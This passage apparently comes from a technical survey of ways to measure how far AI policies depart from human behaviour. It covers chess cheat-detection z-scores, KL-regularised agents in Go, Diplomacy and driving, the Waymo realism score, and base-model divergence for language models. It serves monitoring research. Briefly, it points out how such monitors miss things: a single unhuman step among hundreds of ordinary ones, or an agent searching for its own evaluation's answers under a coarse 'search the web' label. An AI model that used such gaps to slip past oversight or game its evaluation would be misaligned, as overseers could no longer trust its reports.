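An archive is easy to cut off at a certain year, but the remaining games may be too few to match much of the policy's play. A network trained on human games can generalise to positions they don't contain. KataGo is a free Go program that normally plays at superhuman strength, and in July 2024 its developers released an additional network trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, users can set this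 network to predict professional games by historical year.

The program's documentation lists the available settings. Go ranks rise from about 20 kyu, for near-beginners, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

| Setting | Whose moves the network predicts |
|---|---|
| rank_20k to rank_9d | Players of that rank, with modern openings |
| preaz_20k to preaz_9d | Players of that rank, with the opening style of 2016, before AlphaZero |
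| proyear_1800 to proyear_2023 | Professionals and strong trainees in that year and the years around it |

For the closest match to players of a given rank, KataGo's documentation advises evaluating each position once, without search, and choosing moves at random in proportion to the network's probabilities. It also suggests comparing a move's probabilities at two ranks to find mistakes that a slightly stronger player would avoid. Comparing a move's probabilities for two years in the same way would measure how far human practice changed between them.

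For example, suppose an AI plays a move to which the 2015 setting gives a probability of 0.2% and the 2023 setting 15%. The move's surprise is 8.97 bits by the older reference and 2.74 by the newer one. The move is the same in both cases, so the 6.23-bit difference comes entirely from changes in human play. An evaluator needs both numbers to separate such changes from changes in the AI's play.

The dates are approximate. Each year's setting also draws on surrounding years, so the 2015 setting may include games played after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. This matters for scoring move 37 again with this network, because if the training records include the match, the network may have learned the move from the game being tested. The earliest settings presumably rest on little data, since Beheim counts only 2,930 games in GoGoD from 1600 to 1868 and finds that more than half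 of his sample dates from after 2007.

Like Maia-3 in chess, the network is less reliable for the strongest players. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare its predictions to a top player's first instinct "with no reading", meaning without calculating ahead. The documentation also attributes some errors in the network's estimates of who is winning to inaccurately recorded ranks and games by players who secretly used AI. Such records would also distort its move probabilities, as engine accounts do in chess.

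### How far exact matching reaches

Exact matching works for openings because players repeat them. Shin and colleagues found that more than half of novel moves came before move 10, and that 99% of openings were new by move 21. The Novelty Index of nearly every game therefore lies between 39 and 59, and later moves cannot be compared with the archive. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, almost certainly came after the game had left the record, so exact matching could not distinguish it from the most routine reply.

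More data helps surprisingly little. Suppose that two people who have played identically so far choose the same next move with probability m. On average, an archive of N games then contains

N × mᵏ

games that match a given player's first k moves. In the three-move example from the first section, m was 0.46. With that value, an archive of 100,000 games has on average fewer than one match by move 15, and an archive of a million games runs out at move 18. Ten times as many records extend the comparison by only three moves. Real openings start with a higher m, which falls as the game goes on, but the growth with archive size is similarly slow.

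When an archive has many games from the same position, an evaluator can compare how often each move was chosen as well as check whether a move has been played before. Levene and Bar-Ilan (2006), in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, used about a million games between people and 277,000 between chess engines to count how often each side had played each move in 26 positions from openings and early middlegames. When comparing the distributions, they excluded moves with fewer than ten games because such small counts are unreliable.

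From the starting position, people moved the king's pawn two squares in 44.41% of games and engines in 44.44%. Across all 26 positions, about 60% of the moves played by people or engines were played by both. A similarity score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged just above 0.70, where 1 means identical distributions. Levene and Bar-Ilan call the association strong, but judging that requires knowing how similar two sets of human games would be. Engines of that period also commonly used opening books built from human games, so some of the agreement came from those books.

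Another way to measure novelty past the opening is to compare something coarser than exact move sequences. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero-style chess players to differ from one another. They described each player by its average piece occupancy, which is how often each kind of piece stands on each square over its games, and rewarded players for making these averages differ. This measure can compare two players even if they never reach the same position, and it would also work between an AI and a collection of human games. However, the averages lose the order of events, so two players who put their pieces on the same squares for different reasons look alike.

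Exact matching is much harder in open-ended work than in Go. A person or agent fixing a program types file names, search terms and lines of code. If two people choose the same next step only 10% of the time, a new session would typically stop matching any of 100,000 recorded sessions after about five steps, and any of a million after about six. Nearly every session, human or machine, would then be novel almost from the start, so the Novelty Index would be about the same for both.

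Replacing exact actions with labels such as "run the tests" or "search the web" would make sequences repeat again, but the result would depend on the choice of labels. Searching for a library's documentation and searching for the answers to the agent's own evaluation would both be labeled "search the web", and neither would count as new when compared with the archive.

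## Statistical tests for non-human play in chess

An excess-surprise score or a Novelty Index comes with no rule for when it is large enough to act on. Chess officials need such a rule to decide whether a player secretly took moves from an engine, and they need to know how often they will be wrong. Keren (2026) reports in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that the online site Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a method that Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed. It forecasts how often a person of a given rating would choose the same moves as a strong engine, then calculates how unlikely the player's actual rate of agreement is.

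### From engine evaluations to a forecast

Regan and Haworth published the core of the model in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They had Rybka 3, then a leading engine, search 13 plies ahead in each position and evaluate up to 50 legal moves in units of a pawn. The model uses only these evaluations and the move the player chose, not the positions of the pieces. The calculation has three steps.

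1. Find how much worse each move i is than the engine's first choice. Players lose more per move when one side is far ahead, so differences count for less there: a small difference dx at an evaluation of x pawns counts as dx/(1 + |x|). In a level position, a move that is half a pawn worse has a scaled loss δᵢ of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.
2. Turn the loss into a weight between 0 and 1, yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c). The best move has a weight of 1.
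3. Find the probabilities that satisfy pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ) and add up to 1, where p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice.

The third step sets a move's surprise equal to the best move's surprise multiplied by 1/yᵢ. Regan (2024) says in *Time and Difficulty* that a simpler rule, in which surprise rises in proportion to the loss, fails.

The two parameters describe the player. A lower s, for sensitivity, means the player notices smaller differences between moves. A higher c, for consistency, means fewer large mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted them to games in which both players had nearly the same rating, choosing values that brought the forecast frequencies of the best move, the second-best and so on close to the actual ones. The usual method, maximising the probability of the moves played, gave poor forecasts of how often players agreed with the engine.

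The table applies the formulas to a level position with only three moves: the best one, one 0.1 pawns worse and one 0.5 pawns worse. The last two columns give Regan and Haworth's results for games from 2006 to 2009.

| Rating | s | c | Best move | 0.1 worse | 0.5 worse | Forecast agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 67% | 31% | 2% | 56.2% | 56.3% |
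| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 44.0% | 42.9% |

The forecast agreement is the average of p₀ over all the positions the players faced. At every level below 2700 it was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points too high. This error favours an accused player, because a higher forecast makes the same number of matches less unusual.

An evaluator can also use the model in reverse, by fitting s to one player's moves and looking up the rating that has that value. This intrinsic rating doesn't depend on the results of the games. Players rated 2500 had an s of 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s, so a 2500 rating meant about the same quality of play throughout.

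### From the forecast to a z-score

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value. If the player's chance of matching the engine on turn t is pₜ, and the turns are independent, then

z = (matches − Σ pₜ) / √(Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)).

Regan and Haworth assume that a player's moves are independent but concede that consecutive moves are often part of one plan. If this causes matches to cluster, their total varies more than the formula predicts and z is too large.

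Suppose a player rated about 2100 has an expected match rate of 50%. Over 200 moves, or about six games, the expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 7.1. A player with 120 matches has a z-score of about 2.8. An honest player scores that high about once in 430 tries, so screening 10,000 honest players at that threshold would flag about 23 of them.

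The share of players above the threshold who are cheating depends on how common cheating is. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), an article for chess arbiters, gives the usual estimate as one cheat in 10,000 players for in-person chess and about one in 50 for online chess. Among 10,000 players, the threshold would flag about 23 honest players in either setting, along with at most one cheat in person and up to 200 online.

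### What FIDE requires before it acts

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, set much higher thresholds when there is no other evidence.

| Evidence | Minimum z-score | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million |
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 |

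FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already included the thresholds of 5.00 and 2.50. Regan's method is the only one FIDE currently approves. It combines three tests into one z-score: agreement with the engine's first choice, agreement with any move the engine rates equally highly, and the average scaled loss.

A score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut if FIDE opens proceedings. The Fair Play Commission investigates and votes on whether to send the case to a separate ethics commission for judgment. Under the rules, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the player doing better than their rating predicts.

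For online chess, FIDE estimates that a z-score of 4.25 implies odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. Assuming that 1% of players cheat and that every cheat scores above the threshold gives the same figure. The second assumption is generous. If only one cheat in ten scores that high, the odds fall to about 90 to 1, slightly below the 99% to 99.9% confidence FIDE aims for.

The quoted chances also depend on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre. If honest players' scores varied 10% more than the model assumes, a z-score of 5.00 would be nearly ten times as common. Regan describes a case from 2023 that suggests caution. A player rated in the 1400s scored 75 on Regan's quick screening test, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, but won only 4 points out of 9. That score is five standard deviations above the mean, and with almost 100,000 results a year, the bell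 curve predicts one such score in about 35 years.

### Why raw engine agreement misleads

Regan's screening test uses averages for each rating, so its scores are not suitable for a verdict. FIDE's system has a second stage, the full test, which calculates probabilities for the exact positions the player faced and takes hours of computing per game. Regan says the most common result is to clear the player, because the positions turned out to have more obvious best moves than usual.

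The earlier case of 120 matches in 200 moves shows how much this matters. Regan suggests treating about 20% of positions as having a forced or obvious best move. A player with an overall match rate of 50% would then match the engine on 37.5% of the remaining positions. Only the share of obvious positions varies in the table.

| Obvious positions | Expected matches | Standard deviation | z-score for 120 matches |
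|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 112.5 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 125 | 5.3 | −0.9 |

The same 120 matches go from suspicious to slightly below average. The z-score in the first row is higher than the earlier 2.8 because obvious moves add matches without adding variation.

Opening preparation causes a similar problem, because a player who has studied an engine's recommended opening will match its moves without cheating. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight turns of every game, and the screening test also starts at turn 9 by default, but some players' preparation goes deeper. A more precise method is to remove known opening positions wherever they occur. Acher and Esnault (2016) did this in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* to save computing time. Regan and Haworth also left out repeated positions and those in which one side was more than three pawns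 ahead.

Accusers can unintentionally inflate the number of engine matches. An engine often changes its preferred move as it searches, and someone checking a game by hand may count a match if the engine preferred the player's move at any point. They may also notice a run of matches and then calculate how unlikely that run was. Regan's test avoids both errors by fixing the search settings and the range of moves in advance.

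Outsiders can check for such errors only if the method is public. In July 2026, FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players that included unjustified accusations. The commission did not rule on whether his statistical method was valid, since it had not seen all of it.

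### Human move predictors as a second baseline

Regan and Haworth's model can be badly wrong about moves that are hard to find. Suppose that in a level position one move keeps the balance and each of 30 others loses two pawns. The published formulas give a player rated 2000 about a 70% chance of finding the right move. The forecast is the same whether that move is a simple recapture or a sacrifice whose point appears only ten moves later, because the engine's final evaluations are the same. Regan and Haworth propose adding evaluations from shallower searches, which would lower the predicted probability of moves that look strong only in a deep search.

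Models such as Maia predict human moves from the position, so they can give a recapture a high probability and a sacrifice a low one. Keren suggests two baselines of this kind, a general model of human play and a model of the player's own past games. Suppose a player matches the engine on three moves. A raw count of matches is three however hard the moves were. If a predictor gives each move a probability of 2%, people of the same rating would find all three about once in 125,000 attempts. If the moves were recaptures with a probability of 95% each, they would find all three 86% of the time.

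The calculation has to include every move in the game, since choosing the three strangest afterwards would repeat the accuser's error. As described earlier, the predictor is weakest on elite players, and its training data may include games by cheats. A move that looks suspicious by both baselines is therefore better evidence than one that does so by only one.

### How much a few assisted moves help

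Both kinds of test have trouble with a player who cheats only occasionally. Keren measured how much such a player gains, using games between two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500. A third copy, set to its maximum rating of 3190, could supply White's move a limited number of times per game. Keren ran a million games for each strategy, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| When the helper steps in | Assisted moves allowed | White's average score |
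|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.515 |
| At random moments | 5 | 0.585 |
| When the gain exceeds a fixed threshold | 1 | 0.656 |
| When the gain exceeds a fixed threshold | 3 | 0.838 |
| When the gain is at least what waiting should bring | 1 | 0.705 |
| When the gain is at least what waiting should bring | 2 | 0.822 |

One well-timed move helped more than five random ones. By the standard rating formula, raising the score from 0.515 to 0.705 corresponds to a gain of about 140 rating points.

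People would gain less than engines from an assisted move because they are worse at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engine games with human games on Lichess, found an average gap of 0.08 in the final score, and subtracted it to estimate a score of about 0.63 for a person with one assisted move. Keren calls this estimate conservative, but the gap grew with the size of the advantage. From an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. If assisted moves mostly lead to large advantages, a person could gain less than Keren estimates.

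Keren did not test whether any detector would catch these players. A rough calculation with Regan's rates shows that the evidence would build up slowly. Acher and Esnault found that games last 40 moves on average, which leaves about 32 after the first eight. A player rated 1500 would match the engine on about 40% of those, or 12.8 per game, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A player who copied every move from the engine would have 32 matches after one game, for a z-score of 6.9. The table assumes that each assisted move adds one match, which is the most it can add.

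| Assisted moves per game | Games until the expected z-score is 2.50 | Games until it is 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 192 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 |

A typical open tournament has nine rounds, so neither player would usually reach even 2.50 in one event. The official test would probably do better, since it also uses the average loss, which a well-timed engine move may lower by preventing a serious mistake. But a successful cheat's rating rises, which raises the expected number of matches and hides some of the evidence.

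### Single decisions and unfamiliar policies

When the test counts matches, a single move has limited influence on the result. A match on a move with probability p adds 1 − p to the z-score's numerator, so a move that 1 person in 10 would find counts for nearly as much as one that 1 in 10,000 would find. This is a sensible safeguard for officials, who shouldn't convict anyone for one brilliant move, but a serious weakness for someone supervising an AI agent. An agent could take 500 ordinary steps and then one that no person would take, and its z-score would hardly change. There is no limit on how much a single action can add to a measure of surprise, although one surprising action is weak evidence about who took it.

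The tests also measure similarity to a known engine, which a new kind of policy need not resemble. Suppose the expected rate of agreement is 50% and a program matches Stockfish on exactly 100 of 200 moves. Its z-score for agreement is zero, even if no person would have played any of the other 100 moves. The average loss would not reveal those moves either if they were about as good as the ones people usually play. If the program matched on only 70 moves, its z-score would be about −4.2, a large departure from the expected human rate, but a very weak human player would also match far fewer moves than expected.

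Regan and Haworth expect their method to work in any setting where the options have well-defined values. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about the model, describes the general problem as "converting utilities into probabilities". Chess engines provide a value for every legal move, but no comparable program exists for open-ended work. An evaluator can still compare an agent's actions in such work with those of a policy trained to imitate people.

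## Divergence from an imitation policy in games and driving

An imitation policy is trained only to copy recorded human actions, as Maia is in chess. The excess-surprise score compares an agent with such a policy after training. Some researchers instead build the comparison into the agent's objective, rewarding it for winning a game or reaching a destination and penalizing it for moving away from the imitation policy. By changing the size of the penalty, they can see how much the agent gains by departing from human practice.

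### Reward minus a penalty

The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward of π − λ × KL(π‖τ),

where τ is the imitation policy and the weight λ (lambda) sets the price of departure. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected reward of that action. The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards the actions that pay more.

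In the earlier position, people play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Suppose A and B each give a 50% chance of winning and C gives 60%.

| Weight λ | Plays A | Plays B | Plays C | Chance of winning | KL(π‖τ) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 30% | 10% | 51.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 59% | 30% | 11% | 51.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 52.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 16% | 8% | 76% | 57.6% | 1.75 |
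| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60.0% | 3.32 |

At a very large weight the agent matches the imitation policy, including its mistakes, and as the weight falls to zero it comes to follow only the reward, with nothing keeping it close to human behavior. The gain per bit is largest near τ. The first 0.11 bits of divergence add 1.3 percentage points, while the full 3.32 bits add only 9. KL divergence generally grows very slowly close to the reference, so some gain in strength with almost no loss of closeness is to be expected.

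Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the divergence from τ is at most about the highest possible reward divided by λ. This bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it is about 14 bits per decision, more than the surprise of AlphaGo's move 37, so experiments are needed to show how close the agents stay to τ.

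The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose people take some action once in 10,000 times, and an agent takes it once in 20 but otherwise chooses as people do. KL(π‖τ) is then 0.38 bits and KL(τ‖π) only 0.07. The first is sensitive to things the agent does and people don't, and the second to things people do and the agent has dropped. Jacob and colleagues used each direction in a different set of experiments and found that the choice was not critical, but they were trying to build good agents. An evaluator looking for strange actions has more reason to prefer KL(π‖τ).

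### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo did. The search simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have led to good results and moves to which a policy network gives high probability. Earlier work had shown that the preference for probable moves acts as a KL penalty for departing from the network's policy. A constant in the search, c, controls the weight of this penalty. Strong programs normally use a network trained by playing against copies of itself. Jacob and colleagues instead used networks trained on human games. They used Maia for chess and, for Go, a network trained on about 73,000 professional games played from 1900 to 2014. The search ran 50 simulations per move.

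| Whose moves | Network alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals, 2015–16 | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The table gives move-matching accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. A small amount of search made the predictions slightly better, and a light penalty (c = 0.5) made them worse. Strength improved much more. In matches of 1,000 games against the network alone, some settings won more than 90% of games while still predicting human moves better than the network did. Both sides sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, which presumably hurt the unaided network because it would sometimes play an unlikely blunder.

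McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found the opposite, that search made Maia less accurate at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues attributed this to the use of search settings from a standard engine. Whether search makes play less human therefore depends on how strongly it is tied to the human network.

The improvement probably occurred because the imitation policy was weaker than the people it copied. The Maia network for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. People look ahead and the network doesn't, so adding a little search makes it play both better and more like a human. The benefit grew with the players' rating, which fits Carlson's finding that engine evaluations help most in predicting elite players.

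### Diplomacy

Unlike chess and Go, which have two players with opposed interests, Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe, and they need one another's help to make much progress. All players write orders for their units at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, but the support works only if it matches the attack exactly. In the no-press version the players can't exchange messages, so they depend on shared habits to coordinate. Under the usual scoring, seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

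In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, scoring 78% on average over 26 games after a correction for luck. For the full game, they put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. The main opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
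|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did very badly among DORAs, while a single DORA did only slightly worse than average among SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had settled on conventions very different from human ones. The last two rows show that DORA's way of playing also varied between training runs, since two runs that differed only in their random starting point did as badly with each other. A departure score from one run may therefore be a poor predictor of the score from another.

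Another of their agents still drifted from human play, even though it began with networks trained on human games before learning by self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave in human games, though this was more than DORA's 29.1%.

Jacob and colleagues added the penalty to the agent's search. On each turn, their agent takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from an imitation policy and estimates the results with a second network, also trained on human games. It then looks for policies that give every player a good result after subtracting the penalty. They measured how accurately the agent predicted human actions in 226 human games and how well it scored in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human actions as well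 as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

In this game, a mild penalty improves results because the other players behave like people. But even at a penalty weight of zero, Jacob and colleagues' agent could choose only among 30 actions that were likely under the imitation policy, though many turns have more than 10²⁰ legal actions. It therefore could not choose an effective plan that no human would think of.

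*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty in training as well as search. Its agent, Diplodocus, models players as following the imitation policy to different degrees, with a weight for each player drawn from a range. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves using the lowest weight in that range, 0.0001. It therefore predicts human-like play from the others while being fairly free to depart from the imitation policy to find the best reply.

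Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus and other agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. The 62 human players knew that every game included an AI, but not which player it was. Among the 43 players, human and AI, who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, and the human in second place scored 25% over 13 games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. The margin of error for each Diplodocus score is about 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the result doesn't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans. The result also doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from an agent that scored 23% and was trained simply to beat the imitation policy.

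DORA scored close to average among real people, so a policy with alien conventions can still play passably. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how often each agent's network, without search, predicted the orders in about 630 human games. DORA and the agent that started from human play moved further from people as training went on, while one version of Diplodocus kept its accuracy high. The tournament agent also searched, with a tiny penalty, so its actual moves may have been less human than this accuracy suggests.

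### Driving

Drivers also rely on shared habits, and breaking them can cause collisions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of driving from a public dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They then trained agents by self-play in a simulator. Ten times a second, each agent chose one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering, and its only reward was for reaching its destination. The training objective gives 94% of the weight to the reinforcement-learning objective and 6% to KL(τ‖π), which measures how far the trained policy π diverges from the imitation policy τ.

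The agents were tested on 10,000 new scenes. In one test the agent controlled every vehicle, and in the other it controlled one while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recorded drivers | Collided, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
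| Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play agents looked much alike when driving among copies of themselves. The agent without the penalty collided three times as often among recorded drivers as it had among its copies. Some of those collisions are not the agent's fault, because recorded cars don't react to it and may drive into it.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also plotted KL(τ‖π) throughout training. The divergence kept rising for the agent without the penalty and stayed small for the other. Monitoring rewards alone would have missed this, because the two agents' reward curves were similar. Part of the rise may be harmless, since divergence in this direction also grows when an agent becomes more certain of its choices. The penalised agent's low divergence proves little by itself, because training directly pushed it down. More convincing evidence comes from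 the training scenes, where the penalised agent stayed about 60% closer to the recorded human paths and reached its goal only 1% less often.

### The Waymo realism score

Measuring distance from a recorded path penalises an agent for any sensible alternative, such as changing lanes a little later than the recorded driver did. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), the main benchmark for simulated road users, avoids this by comparing distributions. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour and scores a system in five steps.

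1. Show the system one second of a recorded scene and let it simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. *UniMM* (2025) gives these settings, with ten time steps per second.
2. Compute nine features for each simulated road user. As *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists them, four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their angular versions), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision) and two describe the road (driving off it, distance to its edge).
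3. Turn the 32 simulations into a histogram for each feature and road user.
4. Look up the probability that the histogram gives to what the real road user did, and average over time and road users.
5. Combine the nine averages into one score, using fixed weights.

If a simulated car travelled at 10 to 12 metres per second in 30% of the simulated moments, then each moment at which the real car did so scores 0.3. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as measuring the likelihood of the recorded future under the model's own simulations. The score therefore measures how surprising people are by the agent's standards, the reverse of the excess-surprise score for chess. Like KL(τ‖π), it penalises an agent for failing to do what people do, but only lightly for rare strange behaviour.

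The realism score and the older distance measure can rank entries differently. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the system that won the first challenge with a score of 0.5168, reports that the entry closest to the recorded paths did not have the highest realism score. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the formula has changed. For example, the 2024 edition had no feature for traffic lights.

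The most detailed criticism is Cornelisse's blog post *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, which backs its main objections with experiments. Collisions and driving off the road make up half the score, and the motion features only a fifth. The score depends on whether each simulation has a collision, not on how many it has. An exact copy of the recorded driving scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations cut the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single simulation barely changed it. The histograms also discard timing, so hard acceleration early in a scene can score the same as hard acceleration later.

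Errors in the data make this worse. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, but a system scores higher by reproducing them. A hypothetical driver that followed every recorded path exactly but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Cornelisse concludes that safety should be a separate requirement and not part of a realism score. This seems right, since a safer-than-human driver does depart from human practice, but in a way nobody wants to discourage. The challenge's designers, however, meant it for simulated traffic and never proposed it as a test of cars for the road.

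The scale has no clear top either. On data cleaned of errors, a random policy scored 0.454 and the exact copy 0.820. The copy's score is for reproducing one particular drive, and a second person driving the same route would presumably score lower. None of these works measures that human-to-human baseline, so there is no way to tell when a system is humanlike enough.

### How far the imitation policy limits the result

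In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the driving experiment with far more simulation (20 billion steps). They compared their agents with SMART, a model that learns mainly by imitation, using the version trained on the whole Waymo dataset.

| Agent | Human driving used | Waymo realism score | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers |
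|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | none | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The penalty made the agent safer and more realistic. Much of the change was in pace. Agents took an average of 38 time steps to finish a scene without the penalty and 64 with it, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards arriving early, while people are usually content to arrive on time. SMART had the best realism score but more than twice the collisions of the penalised agent, so realism scores and collision rates measure different things. On the 200 hardest scenes, the penalised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

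More human data did not raise the realism score above 0.725, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the imitation policy limits it. They also don't know how sensitive the result is to that policy's flaws. The 2024 experiments provide some evidence on this question. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time, while the trained agents left it 2% to 4% of the time. The agents had learned to ignore most of the bad examples, but they left the road more often as Cornelisse and Vinitsky raised the weight. The divergence also counts an agent's improvements on its reference as departures.

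Making a policy stronger can make it less accurate at predicting human actions, as happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used the same method to build stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games. Reinforcement learning with the penalty raised the stand-ins' average score by 3 to 4 points out of 25 and almost eliminated games with a score of zero, but their accuracy in predicting human actions fell by 3 and 8 percentage points.

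They then asked which other agents could cooperate with the stand-ins. An imitation policy trained on only 1,858 games predicted human actions best among the two-player entries but scored 2.1 points. An agent trained without any human data predicted human actions less well but scored 21.0. A policy can be close to people on average and still score badly, because a team's third mistake ends the game with a score of zero.

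In these games and in driving, agents became much stronger while losing little of their closeness to human behaviour, and none in chess and Go, as long as the penalty was neither very weak nor overwhelming. The main reason is that the imitation policies were worse than the people they copied, so improving them often brought them closer to human behaviour. Because these policies have errors of their own, a small divergence from one does not guarantee closeness to people.

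For open-ended work, the method needs a policy that has learned from a lot of human behaviour in the same kind of task, but it doesn't need an engine. For language models, the base model is an obvious candidate.

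## Token-by-token divergence between a trained language model and its base model

For Diplomacy and driving, researchers had to train an imitation policy on records of human behaviour. Developers of language models already have such a policy, the base model, which has learned only to predict text. The trained model divides text into the same tokens, so researchers can use the base model as the human reference and compare the two at every token.

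### What a base model represents

A base model represents published text, which differs from the way people work. Mathematicians publish proofs without the failed attempts, and programmers publish finished code but seldom the commands, searches and wrong turns that led to it. An agent's trajectory consists largely of such steps, and the base model's probabilities for them depend on the tutorials, forum posts and logs that people happened to put online. An agent may therefore get a high departure score for working in a way that is common among people but rarely written about.

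The prompt also affects which people the base model represents. A base model continues a document in keeping with its beginning, so it makes different predictions for a question laid out like a school exercise than for the same question written like a forum post. The prompt plays the same role as the player's rating in Maia-3, except that nobody knows exactly which people a given prompt selects.

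Some of the training text did not come from people. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studies Olmo-3-7B, a language model whose developers published its training data. The data for a late stage of its training, before any reinforcement learning, include synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions generated by language models. Of these traces, 83% begin with "Okay".

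To test how synthetic text affects a base model, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of 10 billion tokens and repeated the training stage from the same starting point. The probability of "Okay" near the start of an answer fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. The word's surprisal is therefore 2.7 bits under the original base model and 20.9 bits under the retrained one, although human practice is the same in both cases. Synthetic text distorts the base model as a reference for human practice, much as engine accounts distort the human reference in chess.

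### Scoring a trajectory

The measurement has four steps.

1. Give the trained model a task and record its trajectory as a list of tokens.
2. Run both models over that list. At each position, each model outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it.
3. Compute the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position. Leave out text that the trained model did not generate, such as the output of a command.
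4. Summarise the divergences, for example by their total, their average or the share above some threshold.

Suppose a trajectory has reached the end of a calculation and only three words can come next.
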